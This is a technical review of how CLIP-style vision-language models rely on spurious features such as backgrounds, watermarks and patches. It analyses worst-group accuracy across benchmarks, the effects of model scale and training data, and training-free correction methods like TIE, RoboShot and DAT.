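In ISIC, some photographs of benign lesions include a colour patch unrelated to the diagnosis. A model that links the patch with "benign" could miss a cancer photographed with a patch. But the dataset has no group of malignant lesions with a patch, so worst-group accuracy can't capture this error. Comparing accuracy on benign lesions with and without a patch would show whether the patch affects the answer, but Lu and colleagues report neither figure and don't name the worst group. If the worst group is the malignant lesions, a general tendency to answer "benign" would explain the gap even if the patch had no effect.

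On medical image datasets, CLIP can favor one class to an extreme degree. With a general-purpose CLIP backbone, worst-group accuracy on these datasets was 0%, as it would be for a model that gave every image the same answer.

The X-ray result may rest on very few pictures. Lu and colleagues do not list the group sizes, but the worst-group accuracy of 44.83% matches either 13 correct out of 29 or 26 out of 58. Another method in the same table has a worst-group accuracy of 32.75%, which is close to 19 out of 58 (32.76%) but not to any count out of 29. This suggests a group of 58 if both methods did worst on the same one, though other rows in the table fit neither size.

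The 95% margin of error would be about ±18 points for a group of 29 pictures and ±13 points for 58. Even if BiomedCLIP were equally accurate in four groups of 29 to 58 pictures, the lowest group result would average about seven to nine points below the true accuracy. The 17-point gap is therefore weak evidence that gender affects the diagnosis, and the group sizes need checking before anyone draws that conclusion.

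Functional Map of the World (FMoW) covers sites such as airports, farms and hospitals. Its five groups are Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe and Oceania, and each group combines all types of site. A region is therefore neither aligned nor conflicting, and CLIP's accuracy there depends on which sites the region contains. Suppose CLIP recognises 40% of easy sites and 10% of hard ones in every region. It would score 26% in a region where 53% of the pictures show easy sites, and 18% in one where 27% do. This would reproduce the published gap even though region had no effect on how CLIP classifies a given site. To find such an effect, researchers would need to compare the same types of site across regions.

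## Do larger models and better training data close the gap?

Larger backbones do not reliably raise worst-group accuracy. Training data seem to matter more, but it is unclear from the published comparisons whether the amount of data, its filtering or another part of the training makes the difference. The best public models now reach a worst-group accuracy of 89% on CelebA and 86% on UrbanCars, a benchmark with two spurious attributes. Another model with nearly the same ImageNet accuracy reaches only 31% on UrbanCars.

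### Earlier findings on scale

In 2024, Setlur and colleagues concluded that scale does not make zero-shot classification more robust. They tested three CLIP backbones (ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14) trained on datasets of different sizes. On Waterbirds, the gap between average and worst-group accuracy stayed the same or widened as average accuracy rose. The gap shrank when the task was to recognise the background.

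The average and worst-group accuracy of a linear classifier trained on CLIP's fixed embeddings with group labels both rose with model scale on Waterbirds and CelebA. The larger models' embeddings therefore separated the classes better, but zero-shot accuracy with class prompts did not improve. This could happen if the prompts favor one class, since only the trained classifier can adjust its threshold to correct for that.

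*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) had already reported a shortcut that persisted in a larger CLIP model trained on five times as much data. Many of ImageNet's training pictures of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, and so do carton pictures in LAION, the web data behind many public CLIP models. Adding a similar watermark to every picture in ImageNet's validation set raised zero-shot accuracy on cartons by 12 points for a ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-400M and by 16 points for a ViT-H/14 trained on LAION-2B. The class has only 50 validation pictures, so the difference between the two gains amounts to two pictures.

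Results were more favourable to larger models on CounterAnimal, the test set of animals photographed against easy and hard backgrounds. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy fell less from easy to hard backgrounds with larger backbones. They left out ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M because they had used it to choose the groups. The table also gives each drop in standard deviations, using the same conversion as before, which is rough here because the task has 1,000 classes.

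| Drop on CounterAnimal | OpenAI's data: points | OpenAI's data: std. dev. | LAION-2B: points | LAION-2B: std. dev. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 16.5 | 0.45 | 20.0 | 0.54 |
| ViT-L/14 | 15.1 | 0.52 | 16.0 | 0.50 |
| ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | 13.2 | 0.48 | – | – |
| ViT-H/14 | – | – | 12.6 | 0.45 |
| ViT-G/14 | – | – | 13.5 | 0.50 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | – | – | 10.6 | 0.42 |

The trend is partly arithmetic, because a model that is nearly always right has little room for a drop. With LAION-2B, the drop almost halves in points from the smallest backbone to the largest, but shrinks by only about a fifth in standard deviations. With OpenAI's data, the trend disappears. Wang and colleagues report that their conclusions also hold for effective robustness, which compares a model's accuracy on the hard pictures with the accuracy expected from its score on the easy ones.

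More data of the same kind helped little. Going from LAION-400M to LAION-2B reduced the drop from 20.9 to 20.0 points for ViT-B/16 and from 17.6 to 16.0 for ViT-L/14, presumably because larger web datasets contain the same correlations. Filtered data helped more. With ViT-L/14, the drop was 9.4 points for DataComp-1B and 10.2 for DFN-2B, whose image-text pairs were selected from web data by a trained network. The advantage over LAION-2B is again smaller in standard deviations, with drops of 0.40 for DataComp-1B and 0.47 for DFN-2B, compared with 0.50 for LAION-2B.

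### UrbanCars

Li and colleagues built UrbanCars because most benchmarks contain only one shortcut. Each picture shows a car in the centre and a second object to its right, both pasted onto a scene. The class is the type of car, either "urban" (such as sedans and hatchbacks) or "country" (such as trucks and vans). The scene may be an alley or a forest road, and the second object may be a fire hydrant or a cow.

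In the training split, the scene matches the car in 95% of pictures, and the object independently matches it in 95%. Both match in 90.25% of pictures, only one in 9.5%, and neither in 0.25%. The test split has eight equally large groups. Published worst-group accuracies for single models differ by multiples of 0.8 points, which implies 125 pictures per group. For an accuracy near 50%, the 95% margin of error is therefore about plus or minus nine points.

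Li and colleagues had reservations about worst-group accuracy here because, for trained classifiers, it mostly reflects the groups in which both the scene and the object conflict with the car. They preferred to measure how far accuracy falls below the average on three sets of pictures: those where only the scene conflicts with the car, those where only the object does, and those where both do. These measures have another advantage for zero-shot models, because each combines both types of car and is therefore less affected by a preference for one class.

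### A survey of 194 models

Sarridis and colleagues tested 194 models, nearly every one in OpenCLIP, on ImageNet, CelebA and UrbanCars, but not on Waterbirds. The models belong to 16 families and have between 63 million and 3.6 billion parameters. Their 24 training datasets contain between 13 million and 12.8 billion image-text pairs each.

They related each design choice to accuracy with Spearman's rank correlation. This ranks the models by, say, size and by accuracy, and compares the two rankings. Without ties, the formula is

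$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where d_i is the difference between model i's two ranks and n is the number of models. The result is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

| Rank correlation with | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
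| Size of training dataset | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Number of image patches | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| Patch width | −0.60 | −0.38 | −0.22 |
| Image size | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.19 |

Larger models are clearly more accurate on ImageNet, but model size is almost unrelated to worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars. The correlation between accuracy and training data size falls much less from ImageNet to UrbanCars. ImageNet accuracy is also a poor guide to worst-group accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.68 on CelebA and 0.27 on UrbanCars.

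Sarridis and colleagues attribute the declining correlations to the number of spurious attributes, which rises from none on ImageNet to one on CelebA and two on UrbanCars. But the benchmarks differ in much more than that number, since CelebA contains real portraits while UrbanCars contains cars pasted onto backgrounds. The breakdown of UrbanCars by conflicting attribute is a better test of their explanation.

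| Rank correlation with accuracy on UrbanCars | Parameters | Data size |
|---|---|---|
| Scene and object both match the car | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Only the scene conflicts | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Only the object conflicts | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Both conflict | 0.16 | 0.54 |

In the two middle rows, the correlation with model size hardly changes when the background is misleading but halves when the second object is, so the number of misleading cues is not decisive. Model size seems to help less against a misleading second object than against a misleading background, which is the cue that Waterbirds tests.

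Sarridis and colleagues also infer that larger models are better at exploiting context. The correlations don't establish this, because they measure how consistently accuracy rises with size, not how much it rises. A direct test would compare how much each model's accuracy drops between pictures with matching context and pictures with conflicting context.

### Larger backbones with the same training data

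Correlations across public models mix the effect of size with other factors, since the smallest models often have the oldest designs and the least training data. Sarridis and colleagues therefore compared backbones within 11 sets of models that shared a family, a training dataset, an image size and a patch size. Across the 26 pairs of a smaller and a larger backbone in these sets, the larger one scored on average 2.6 points higher on ImageNet, 0.6 points lower on CelebA's worst group and 4.2 points lower on UrbanCars' worst group.

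The mean loss of 4.2 points is weak evidence that larger backbones reduce worst-group accuracy. It averages 12 gains, 13 losses and one tie, ranging from a 35-point gain to a 48-point loss. The changes have a standard deviation of 24 points, so the margin of error would be about ten points even if the 26 comparisons were independent. They are not independent, because a set with three model sizes contributes three overlapping pairs and a set with four contributes six.

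The loss also comes from one group of models, Google's CLIP successors SigLIP and SigLIP 2. Their nine pairs average −14.9 points, while the other 17 average +1.5. Worst-group accuracy fell in all five steps from a Base to a Large SigLIP backbone, by 30 points on average, but rose in both steps from Large to the next size.

The table shows the sets with the smallest images (224 pixels for the first four rows, 256 for the others). CLIPA is a way to train CLIP with less compute, WebLI is Google's multilingual web dataset, and MetaCLIP 2 uses data from a curated web crawl. The last column is for ViT-bigG/14, except in the bottom row, where it is for the largest SigLIP 2 backbone.

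| UrbanCars worst group (%) | Base | Large | Huge | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, LAION-2B | – | 72.8 | 48.8 | 78.4 |
| CLIP, CommonCrawl-2.5B | – | 48.0 | 26.8 | 55.6 |
| CLIPA, DataComp-1B | – | 52.8 | 79.2 | 58.4 |
| CLIP, MetaCLIP2-2.5B | – | – | 46.1 | 52.0 |
| SigLIP, WebLI-10B | 61.6 | 36.8 | – | – |
| SigLIP 2, WebLI-10B | 82.4 | 34.4 | – | 50.4 |

Of the three backbone sizes, Huge does worst when trained on LAION-2B or CommonCrawl-2.5B and best when trained on DataComp-1B. Sampling error is too small to explain swings of 20 to 50 points between neighbouring sizes, and reliance on the background seems unlikely to rise and fall so abruptly.

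A preference for one class could produce such swings. Suppose a model ignores the scene and the second object and recognises 89% of both types of car. Moving its threshold by one standard deviation would lower accuracy to 60% for one class and raise it to 99% for the other. Worst-group accuracy would fall by almost 30 points even though the model uses no shortcut. CLIP's ViT-L/14@336px had a preference of about this size on Waterbirds.

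The prompts may encourage such a preference. The country class includes vans and many SUVs, but its prompts name only trucks, jeeps and pickups. A larger model may recognise minivans better but still have no suitable label for them. Sarridis and colleagues did not publish accuracies for the eight groups, so readers can't check this.

### Which encoder is larger?

The number of parameters is also a crude measure of size, because it adds the image and text encoders together. In *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance*, Char, Domingo-Enrich and Balestriero (2026) varied the two separately. They trained all 30 combinations of five image encoders (10 to 352 million parameters) and six text encoders (3 to 145 million) on each of two public datasets, one with 3 million image-text pairs and the other with 12 million.

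For most image encoders, zero-shot accuracy rose with the size of the text encoder up to a point and then fell. On the larger dataset, the standard ViT-B/16 design averaged 37.7% over 30 tasks, while a model with a smaller image encoder and a much smaller text encoder averaged 37.9% with 55% fewer parameters. Total parameter count explained only about 31% of the variation in accuracy. A formula that treated the encoders separately and penalised a mismatch between their sizes explained 94% on encoder combinations left out of the fit.

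Char and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting in the text encoder. The decline disappeared when they applied a stronger penalty on large weights in that encoder. Accuracy also did not decline when they replaced zero-shot classification with a linear classifier that was trained on the image embeddings and did not use the text encoder. This resembles the earlier result on Waterbirds, where larger models had better image embeddings without better zero-shot results. But these models are small by current standards, and the experiments did not measure worst-group accuracy, so the link to spurious attributes is only a possibility.

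### More data or better data?

Sarridis and colleagues conclude that curating training data can raise worst-group accuracy by up to 25 points. In their comparison on UrbanCars, models trained on the curated DFNDR-2B dataset average 78.7% in the worst group, while models trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B, which they call unfiltered, average 54.1%.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of curation. DFNDR-2B's averages are close to the MobileCLIP2 family's on all three benchmarks, and MetaCLIP-5.4B's are identical to the PE family's, so dataset and architecture largely coincide. The CommonCrawl average also includes the low scores of the Large, Huge and bigG backbones shown above. The CommonCrawl Base backbones score about 70%, only eight to ten points below DFNDR-2B's average.

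The "unfiltered" label is also questionable. OpenCLIP uses the tag "fullcc" (full CommonCrawl) for MetaCLIP models trained on 2.5 billion curated pairs. These may be the models in question, and if so, both datasets in the comparison are curated.

Other datasets don't show a consistent benefit from curation on UrbanCars:

| Dataset | Selection | CelebA worst group (%) | UrbanCars worst group (%) |
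|---|---|---|---|
| DataComp-1B | Filtered | 81.1 | 62.0 |
| CommonPool-1B | Unfiltered | 52.7 | 62.0 |
| DFN-2B | Filtered | 73.3 | 62.8 |
| LAION-2B | Loosely filtered | 76.0 | 62.2 |
| MetaCLIP2-2.5B | Curated | 84.2 | 49.7 |
| DFN-5B | Filtered | 86.2 | 77.0 |

DataComp-1B and CommonPool-1B have the same average on UrbanCars, although DataComp-1B is 28 points ahead on CelebA. The curated MetaCLIP2-2.5B has a lower UrbanCars average than CommonCrawl-2.5B. DFN-5B does well on both benchmarks, but it is larger than DFN-2B, and both DFN-5B models among the best performers use a Huge backbone. These averages cover only the models available for each dataset, so they don't rule out that filtering helps when everything else is equal.

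The correlation with data size depends partly on very weak models. Across the 19 datasets with published averages, the rank correlation between size and UrbanCars worst-group accuracy is 0.63 if each dataset counts once. It falls to 0.38 without the three datasets that have fewer than 400 million pairs, and with only 16 datasets left, a correlation below about 0.5 could be due to chance. The models trained on the smallest dataset classify only 3.8% of ImageNet pictures correctly. More data clearly helps such models, but we can infer little from this about the benefit of going from 400 million pairs to several billion.

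### Patch size and resolution

The Base backbones allow a closer comparison because several datasets have both a model with 16-pixel patches and one with 32-pixel patches. A 224-by-224-pixel image contains 196 of the smaller patches or 49 of the larger ones.

| UrbanCars worst group, Base backbone (%) | 16-pixel patches | 32-pixel patches | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, OpenAI's 400M pairs | 51.2 | 29.6 | −21.6 |
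| CLIP, LAION-400M | 66.4 | 52.0 | −14.4 |
| CLIP, MetaCLIP-400M | 71.2 | 54.4 | −16.8 |
| CLIP, DataComp-1B | 61.2 | 70.4 | +9.2 |
| CLIP, LAION-2B | 67.2 | 66.0 | −1.2 |
| CLIP, CommonCrawl-2.5B | 70.8 | 69.2 | −1.6 |
| SigLIP 2, WebLI-10B | 80.4 | 79.2 | −1.2 |

Sarridis and colleagues report a mean loss of 6.8 points with larger patches. Nearly all of it comes from the three training datasets with 400 million pairs, where the loss averages 17.6 points. With more data, patch size hardly matters, except for DataComp-1B, where the model with larger patches does better. Something besides patch size probably differs between the two DataComp-1B models, because the one with larger patches is also 4.5 points better on ImageNet, whereas larger-patch models trained on every other dataset are worse on it.

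In the same table, more data seems to help mainly models with large patches. CLIP models trained on at least a billion pairs average 23 points higher than those trained on 400 million when the patches are 32 pixels wide, but only 3.5 points higher when they are 16 pixels wide. There are only three datasets on each side, so this pattern still needs to be tested.

On CelebA, larger patches raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 1.6 points, though it rose for some datasets and fell for others. Fine detail may matter less for recognizing hair in a portrait than for recognizing a car in a crowded scene.

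Higher resolution had a small and uneven effect. Over 25 matched comparisons, it raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 3.4 points on UrbanCars and lowered it by an average of 0.3 on CelebA. Some individual changes were much larger. With MetaCLIP 2, going from 224 to 378 pixels raised UrbanCars accuracy from 46.1% to 76.8% for the Huge backbone and lowered it from 52.0% to 31.2% for bigG.

### The strongest models

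Six models rank in the top 20 on both CelebA and UrbanCars, compared with about two expected by chance. The gains on the two benchmarks are therefore loosely connected.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy (%) | CelebA worst group (%) | UrbanCars worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP SO400M/14, 384 pixels | 83.1 | 89.2 | 86.4 |
| CLIP ViT-H/14, DFN-5B | 83.4 | 87.0 | 84.8 |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-B/16 | 79.2 | 87.2 | 83.2 |
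| SigLIP SO400M/14, 378 pixels | 83.1 | 88.3 | 81.6 |
| SigLIP SO400M/16, multilingual, 256 pixels | 81.5 | 87.8 | 80.0 |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14, LAION-2B | 80.1 | 87.6 | 78.4 |

The list includes both a Base backbone and a bigG, so a high score doesn't require a particular model size. OpenAI's models average 70.6% on CelebA and 48.7% on UrbanCars. The gap is therefore much smaller for some newer models. The first model scores 86.4% on its worst UrbanCars group, which makes up an eighth of the test pictures, so its gap on that benchmark can't exceed 12 points.

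The order within the table is less certain. The margin of error on UrbanCars is six to seven points for each model, and picking the best of 194 favours models that scored high by chance. A newer version does not necessarily do better on UrbanCars. SigLIP 2's SO400M/16 at 384 pixels reaches 84.2% on ImageNet, higher than the first model in the table, but only 48.8% on UrbanCars. A user who needs high worst-group accuracy has to measure it for the checkpoint and prompts they plan to use.

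### Does the earlier claim about scale still hold?

The claim that scale does not help holds better for backbone size than for training data, but even the result for size depends on the prompts. When Sarridis and colleagues repeated the bias tests with the 80 standard templates, the correlation between parameter count and worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars rose from 0.05 to 0.19, which would be significantly above zero if the 194 models were independent. The relationship is still weak, and weaker than on CelebA (0.49) and ImageNet (0.68).

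In the same check, the correlation between data size and worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars rose from 0.41 to 0.49. The correlation between data size and ImageNet accuracy fell from 0.59 to 0.53, but it should not have changed, because the original ImageNet test already used those templates. Either the set of models differed or one of the figures is wrong.

The question is more open for Waterbirds, where Setlur and colleagues made their claim. Neither CelebA nor UrbanCars can substitute for Waterbirds, and the smaller drops on CounterAnimal suggest that larger backbones may lose somewhat less accuracy on unusual backgrounds. A decisive test would be to train several backbone sizes on the same data, repeat each training run, and report accuracy in every group with more than one set of class names. The repeated runs would show whether a 40-point difference between two sizes is due to size or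 could also occur between two models of the same size.

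## How much can be recovered without retraining, and is it still zero-shot?

Corrections that leave CLIP's encoders unchanged have raised ViT-L/14's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 31.9% to about 80%. This fits the earlier evidence that the frozen embeddings contain information about the bird that the class prompts miss. But the highest scores depend on labels that a zero-shot classifier doesn't have.

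### Subtracting the background

Lu and colleagues call their correction TIE, for "text prompt based image embedding translation". It has four steps:

1. Embed a text that describes only the background, such as "a photo with a water background", and scale the embedding to length 1. Call it v_a.
2. Project the embeddings of all pictures with that background onto v_a and average the results. This gives the scale λ_a.
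3. Subtract λ_a v_a from the embedding of each picture with that background.
4. Classify the shifted embeddings with the ordinary class prompts.

In their Gaussian model of the embeddings, this is the best possible shift if v_a points exactly along the background coordinate.

TIE takes the background of each test picture from the dataset's labels. A second version, TIE\*, uses CLIP to predict the background by choosing the text most similar to the picture.

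| Worst group (%) | Waterbirds: uncorrected | Waterbirds: TIE | Waterbirds: TIE\* | CelebA: uncorrected | CelebA: TIE | CelebA: TIE\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 41.4 | 71.4 | 61.2 | 78.9 | 82.6 | 82.6 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 31.9 | 78.8 | 61.6 | 73.4 | 84.6 | 82.0 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 35.4 | 53.0 | 34.1 | 69.7 | 75.3 | 75.3 |

### One threshold per background

Like the shift by gender on CelebA, TIE's shift by background only gives each background its own threshold. If h is a picture's embedding and w is the "waterbird" text embedding minus the "landbird" one, the score after the correction is

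$$(h-\lambda_a v_a)\cdot w \;=\; h\cdot w-\lambda_a\,(v_a\cdot w)$$

TIE therefore ranks the pictures on each background in the same order as before, so it can help only if CLIP's scores already separate the two kinds of bird on that background.

The four group accuracies that Yang and colleagues published give a rough idea of how much adjusting thresholds alone could improve worst-group accuracy. The estimates below use the same normal-distribution formula as before. Those for ViT-L/14 are based on the closely related ViT-L/14@336px.

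| Worst group on Waterbirds (%) | ResNet-50 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Best single threshold, estimated | 52 | 67 |
| Best threshold for each background, estimated | 73 | 76 |
| TIE | 53.0 | 78.8 |
| TIE\* | 34.1 | 61.6 |

With ViT-L/14 and the true backgrounds, TIE does about as well as two ideal thresholds. Much of its gain probably comes from correcting the model's preference for "landbird", since a single threshold could reach about 67%. TIE\* scores below that, so its result doesn't show that it corrected for the background.

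With ResNet-50, TIE falls about 20 points short of the estimate, so it must have moved the thresholds by the wrong amounts. Lu and colleagues suspect that the text direction for a background doesn't match the direction in which ResNet-50's image embeddings represent it.

An experiment by Wu and Cai also suggests that the background is only part of the problem for ViT-L/14. When they gave the model only the segmented bird, worst-group accuracy was 56.5%. Their full method, which keeps the background but alters it until it is equally similar to both class prompts, reaches 71.6%. Some of the errors on segmented birds may occur because cut-out birds are unusual images, but a preference for one class could also cause errors after the background is removed.

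### Why wrong guesses hurt

If CLIP guesses the background wrong, TIE\* shifts the image embedding in the wrong direction. Suppose CLIP mistakes the land behind a waterbird for water. TIE\* then subtracts a water component that the embedding doesn't have, which moves it towards "landbird". It also leaves in place the land component, which already favoured "landbird".

| Picture | Shift after a correct guess | Shift after a wrong guess |
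|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | Towards "waterbird" | Towards "landbird" |
| Landbird on water | Towards "landbird" | Towards "waterbird" |
| Waterbird on water | Towards "landbird" | Towards "waterbird" |
| Landbird on land | Towards "waterbird" | Towards "landbird" |

In the two conflicting groups, a wrong guess moves the picture towards the wrong class. Wrong guesses may also be more common in these groups. If CLIP associates waterbirds with water, a waterbird makes "a photo with a water background" a better match, even when the bird is in a forest.

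The published accuracies give a lower bound on how often CLIP guesses the background wrong. With ViT-L/14, the worst group under TIE\* must be landbirds, because its accuracy of 61.60% matches 1,389 correct out of 2,255, the size of each landbird group, and no count out of 642, the size of each waterbird group. When the true backgrounds are used, at least 78.8% of the same group is classified correctly. A correct guess shifts the embedding almost as the true label does, so CLIP must have misjudged the background in at least 17% of those pictures. The same calculation for ResNet-50 gives a lower bound of 19% for a waterbird group.

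ResNet-50 scored 34.1% with guessed backgrounds, getting only eight fewer pictures right than it did uncorrected. That difference is too small to show that TIE\* did harm, but the wrong guesses cancelled the entire 18-point gain that TIE achieved with the true labels.

On CelebA, guessed labels work almost as well as true ones, which fits this explanation because CLIP recognises gender very reliably. Setlur and colleagues' prompts also identified the Waterbirds backgrounds reliably, so better background prompts might recover some of the loss. With ViT-B/32, TIE\* scored between 56.1% and 67.6% depending on the prompt wording.

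A few background labels help too. Lu and colleagues trained a small network, ResNet-18, on 100 to 1,000 labelled pictures to recognise backgrounds, then used its predictions with ViT-B/32. Worst-group accuracy rose almost in proportion to the accuracy of the predictions, and with 1,000 pictures it nearly matched the result with true background labels.

### Removing a direction from the text or the image

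Chuang and colleagues correct only the text embeddings. They embed prompts that describe the spurious attribute, then project the class embeddings to remove the directions of these prompt embeddings. This could make the "waterbird" embedding less associated with water backgrounds. Because a few prompts define the directions only roughly, the method also calibrates the projection so that prompts differing only in the attribute have similar embeddings.

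In tests by Lu and colleagues, the calibrated projection raised ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 64.8%, higher than TIE reached even with true labels. But on the ISIC skin lesions, it lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.2% to 21.4%.

RoboShot, the method in *Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models*, asks a language model which differences between the classes are spurious and which are real. For Waterbirds, the spurious difference might be "water background" versus "land background", and the real one "short beak" versus "long beak". The difference between the two text embeddings in each pair gives a direction. RoboShot removes the spurious directions from the image embedding and doubles the embedding's component along each of the others.

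In the earlier invented example of a landbird on water, removing an imperfect background direction lowers the score for "waterbird" from 0.10 to −0.14, which corrects the answer. Boosting the helpful direction then widens the margin.

It matters little whether a method removes a direction from the image or the text. For an image embedding x, a text embedding u and a direction v of length 1,

$$\big(x-(x\cdot v)v\big)\cdot u \;=\; x\cdot\big(u-(u\cdot v)v\big)$$

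The two methods give identical scores until the text embeddings are rescaled to length 1. They therefore differ mainly in their calibration, their boosting and how they choose the directions.

Removing a direction subtracts each picture's own background component, while TIE subtracts the average. Removal therefore also eliminates variation between backgrounds, but it requires an accurate direction. In the Gaussian model with equal weights for bird and background, accuracy in the conflicting groups is 50% without correction. With a perfect background direction, removal raises worst-group accuracy to 84% and TIE raises it to 76%. If the direction also has a bird component half as large as its background component, removal gives 67% and TIE gives 71%.

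Lu and colleagues compared RoboShot and TIE on 36 pairs of background words, such as "desert" and "pond", and found that TIE was less sensitive to the choice of pair. RoboShot's own results are mixed. On Waterbirds, it raised worst-group accuracy from 27.3% to 45.2% for ViT-L/14 but lowered it from 50.3% to 41.0% for ALIGN.

All these methods can remove only what a user or a language model has named. In one Waterbirds picture with a prominent watermark, TIE left the saliency map on the watermark when given a "water background" prompt, but shifted it to the bird when given a prompt about a watermark instead.

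### Density-aware translation

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues compare each test picture with reference pictures as well as with texts. For every combination of class and attribute, they choose a small reference set whose average embedding is close to the group's mean. They then divide the picture's similarity to the group prompt by a measure of how isolated the picture is from that set:

$$\tilde{s}_{y,a}(x)=\frac{\cos\big(\phi_I(x),\phi_T(t_{y,a})\big)}{\big(D_{y,a}(x)+\varepsilon\big)^{\eta}},\qquad D_{y,a}(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{r\in N_k(x)}\frac{d_k(x)}{d_k(r)}$$

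N_k(x) contains the k nearest pictures in the reference set, and d_k is the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour. D is about 1 if the picture lies as close to its neighbours as they do to theirs, and larger if it is more isolated. The exponent η sets the strength of the correction, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

The method also averages three scores for each class: its two corrected group scores and its ordinary class-prompt score. It then predicts the class with the highest value among the four group scores and two class averages.

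A small difference in density can outweigh a difference in similarity to the text. Suppose a picture has a similarity of 0.26 to the wrong group, where D is 1.02, and 0.25 to the right group, where D is 1.00. The wrong group still scores higher with η = 1 (0.255 to 0.250), but the right group scores higher with η = 10 (0.250 to 0.213).

On Waterbirds, DAT uses attribute labels and η = 10, while DAT\* guesses the backgrounds of the reference pictures and uses η = 1. With ViT-L/14, DAT reaches 83.3% worst-group accuracy and DAT\* reaches 79.8%. With ResNet-50, DAT reaches 75.1% and DAT\* reaches 63.7%.

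Part of this success remains unexplained, because the density measurements described earlier favour the wrong class for waterbirds on land. Classifying by D alone, without text, would show how much the reference pictures contribute. The published ablations vary the density measure and how the scores are combined, but they all use text.

### What each method uses

The table gives worst-group accuracies for ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds. The text projection and RoboShot scores come from the same tests as TIE's.

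| Method | Attribute labels | Class labels | Training-split pictures | Language model | Worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text projection, calibrated | No | No | No | No | 58.6 |
| RoboShot | No | No | No | Yes | 45.2 |
| TIE | For every test picture | No | For the scale | No | 78.8 |
| TIE\* | No, guessed | No | For the scale | No | 61.6 |
| DAT | For reference pictures | For reference pictures | 224 | No | 83.3 |
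| DAT\* | No, guessed | For reference pictures | 224 | No | 79.8 |

The entries for TIE's scale follow Hasanebrahimi and colleagues, who report that TIE's public code computes λ_a from the training split. The formula needs only images sorted by background, so TIE\* could in principle use the unlabelled test images.

"With labels" also means different things for TIE and DAT. TIE needs the true background label of each picture it classifies. DAT needs bird and background labels for its reference sets, but none for the test pictures.

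### Is a method with labelled reference pictures zero-shot?

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues argue that their method is still zero-shot because the model never trains on the reference pictures and its parameters stay fixed. The method uses the pictures only to describe the shape of each group in the embedding space. They also point out that other methods described as zero-shot use extra data. Besides TIE's scales, they mention that *PerceptionCLIP* can retrieve large numbers of images and texts to find relevant attributes, and that one variant of RoboShot uses unlabelled training pictures and a small labelled validation set.

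Keeping the encoder fixed is arguably not enough to make a method zero-shot if the method uses class labels. A nearest-neighbour classifier also leaves the encoder fixed, yet it learns the task from labelled examples. If fixed parameters were enough, running such a classifier on the entire Waterbirds training split would count as zero-shot. DAT\* has the same problem, because it infers only the backgrounds and still sorts the reference images by their true class.

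The comparison with other methods is also uneven. TIE's scales require no class labels, and RoboShot has a variant, separate from its main method, that uses labelled validation images.

The reference pictures are also hard to obtain outside a benchmark. DAT uses 56 pictures per group on Waterbirds, which takes every picture of a waterbird on land in the training split. A user starting from a similar unlabelled collection would have to search thousands of pictures to find them. The labels don't have to be perfect, though. When Hasanebrahimi and colleagues assigned 15% of the reference pictures to the wrong group, DAT's score with ViT-L/14 hardly changed.

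If zero-shot means using no labelled examples of the task, DAT and DAT\* are training-free few-shot methods. Their results are still useful, but part of the gap between 79.8% for DAT\* and 61.6% for TIE\* comes from the 224 class labels that DAT\* uses.

### Training a classifier on the same features

If labelled pictures are available, the natural alternative is to train a classifier on the frozen embeddings. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Project-Probe-Aggregate*, propose a way to do this without labelling the backgrounds of the training pictures:

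1. Remove the directions of the class prompts from the image embeddings and train a linear classifier on the remainder. With less information about the bird available, this classifier relies more on the background.
2. Treat the pictures it gets wrong as the likely conflicting ones. Each class then splits into two estimated groups.
3. Train a second linear classifier to recognise these groups, adding the logarithm of each group's frequency to its score during training. Leaving this term out at test time stops the classifier from favouring the common groups.
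4. Add the weights of the two groups in each class to obtain the final classifier.

With ResNet-50, the first classifier misclassified 45 of the 56 waterbirds on land in the training split (80.4%). The table compares the finished method, PPA, with other linear classifiers trained on frozen features. GroupDRO minimises the worst group's loss, as in the original Waterbirds experiments.

| Worst group (%) | Group labels for training | Waterbirds: ResNet-50 | Waterbirds: ViT-L/14 | CelebA: ViT-L/14 |
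|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear classifier | No | 7.9 | 65.9 | 28.3 |
| PPA | No | 84.3 | 87.2 | 90.4 |
| GroupDRO | Yes | 75.1 | 90.8 | 88.3 |

PPA still needs some group labels, because Zhu and colleagues chose the final model by its worst-group accuracy on the validation split. Their zero-shot baselines on Waterbirds (54.2% for ResNet-50 and 26.5% for ViT-L/14) differ from those of Lu and colleagues, so the final scores are easier to compare than the gains over the baselines.

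With ResNet-50, worst-group accuracy on the same embeddings ranges from 7.9% to 84.3%, depending only on how the linear classifier was trained. PPA also exceeds the roughly 73% that the ordinary prompts could achieve with the best pair of thresholds. The prompts therefore seem to give ResNet-50 both a poor direction for separating the birds and poorly placed thresholds.

On Waterbirds with ViT-L/14, DAT comes within four points of PPA while using far fewer labelled images. That gap is about as large as the margin of error for comparing two separate samples of 642 waterbirds. With ResNet-50, the gap is nine points.

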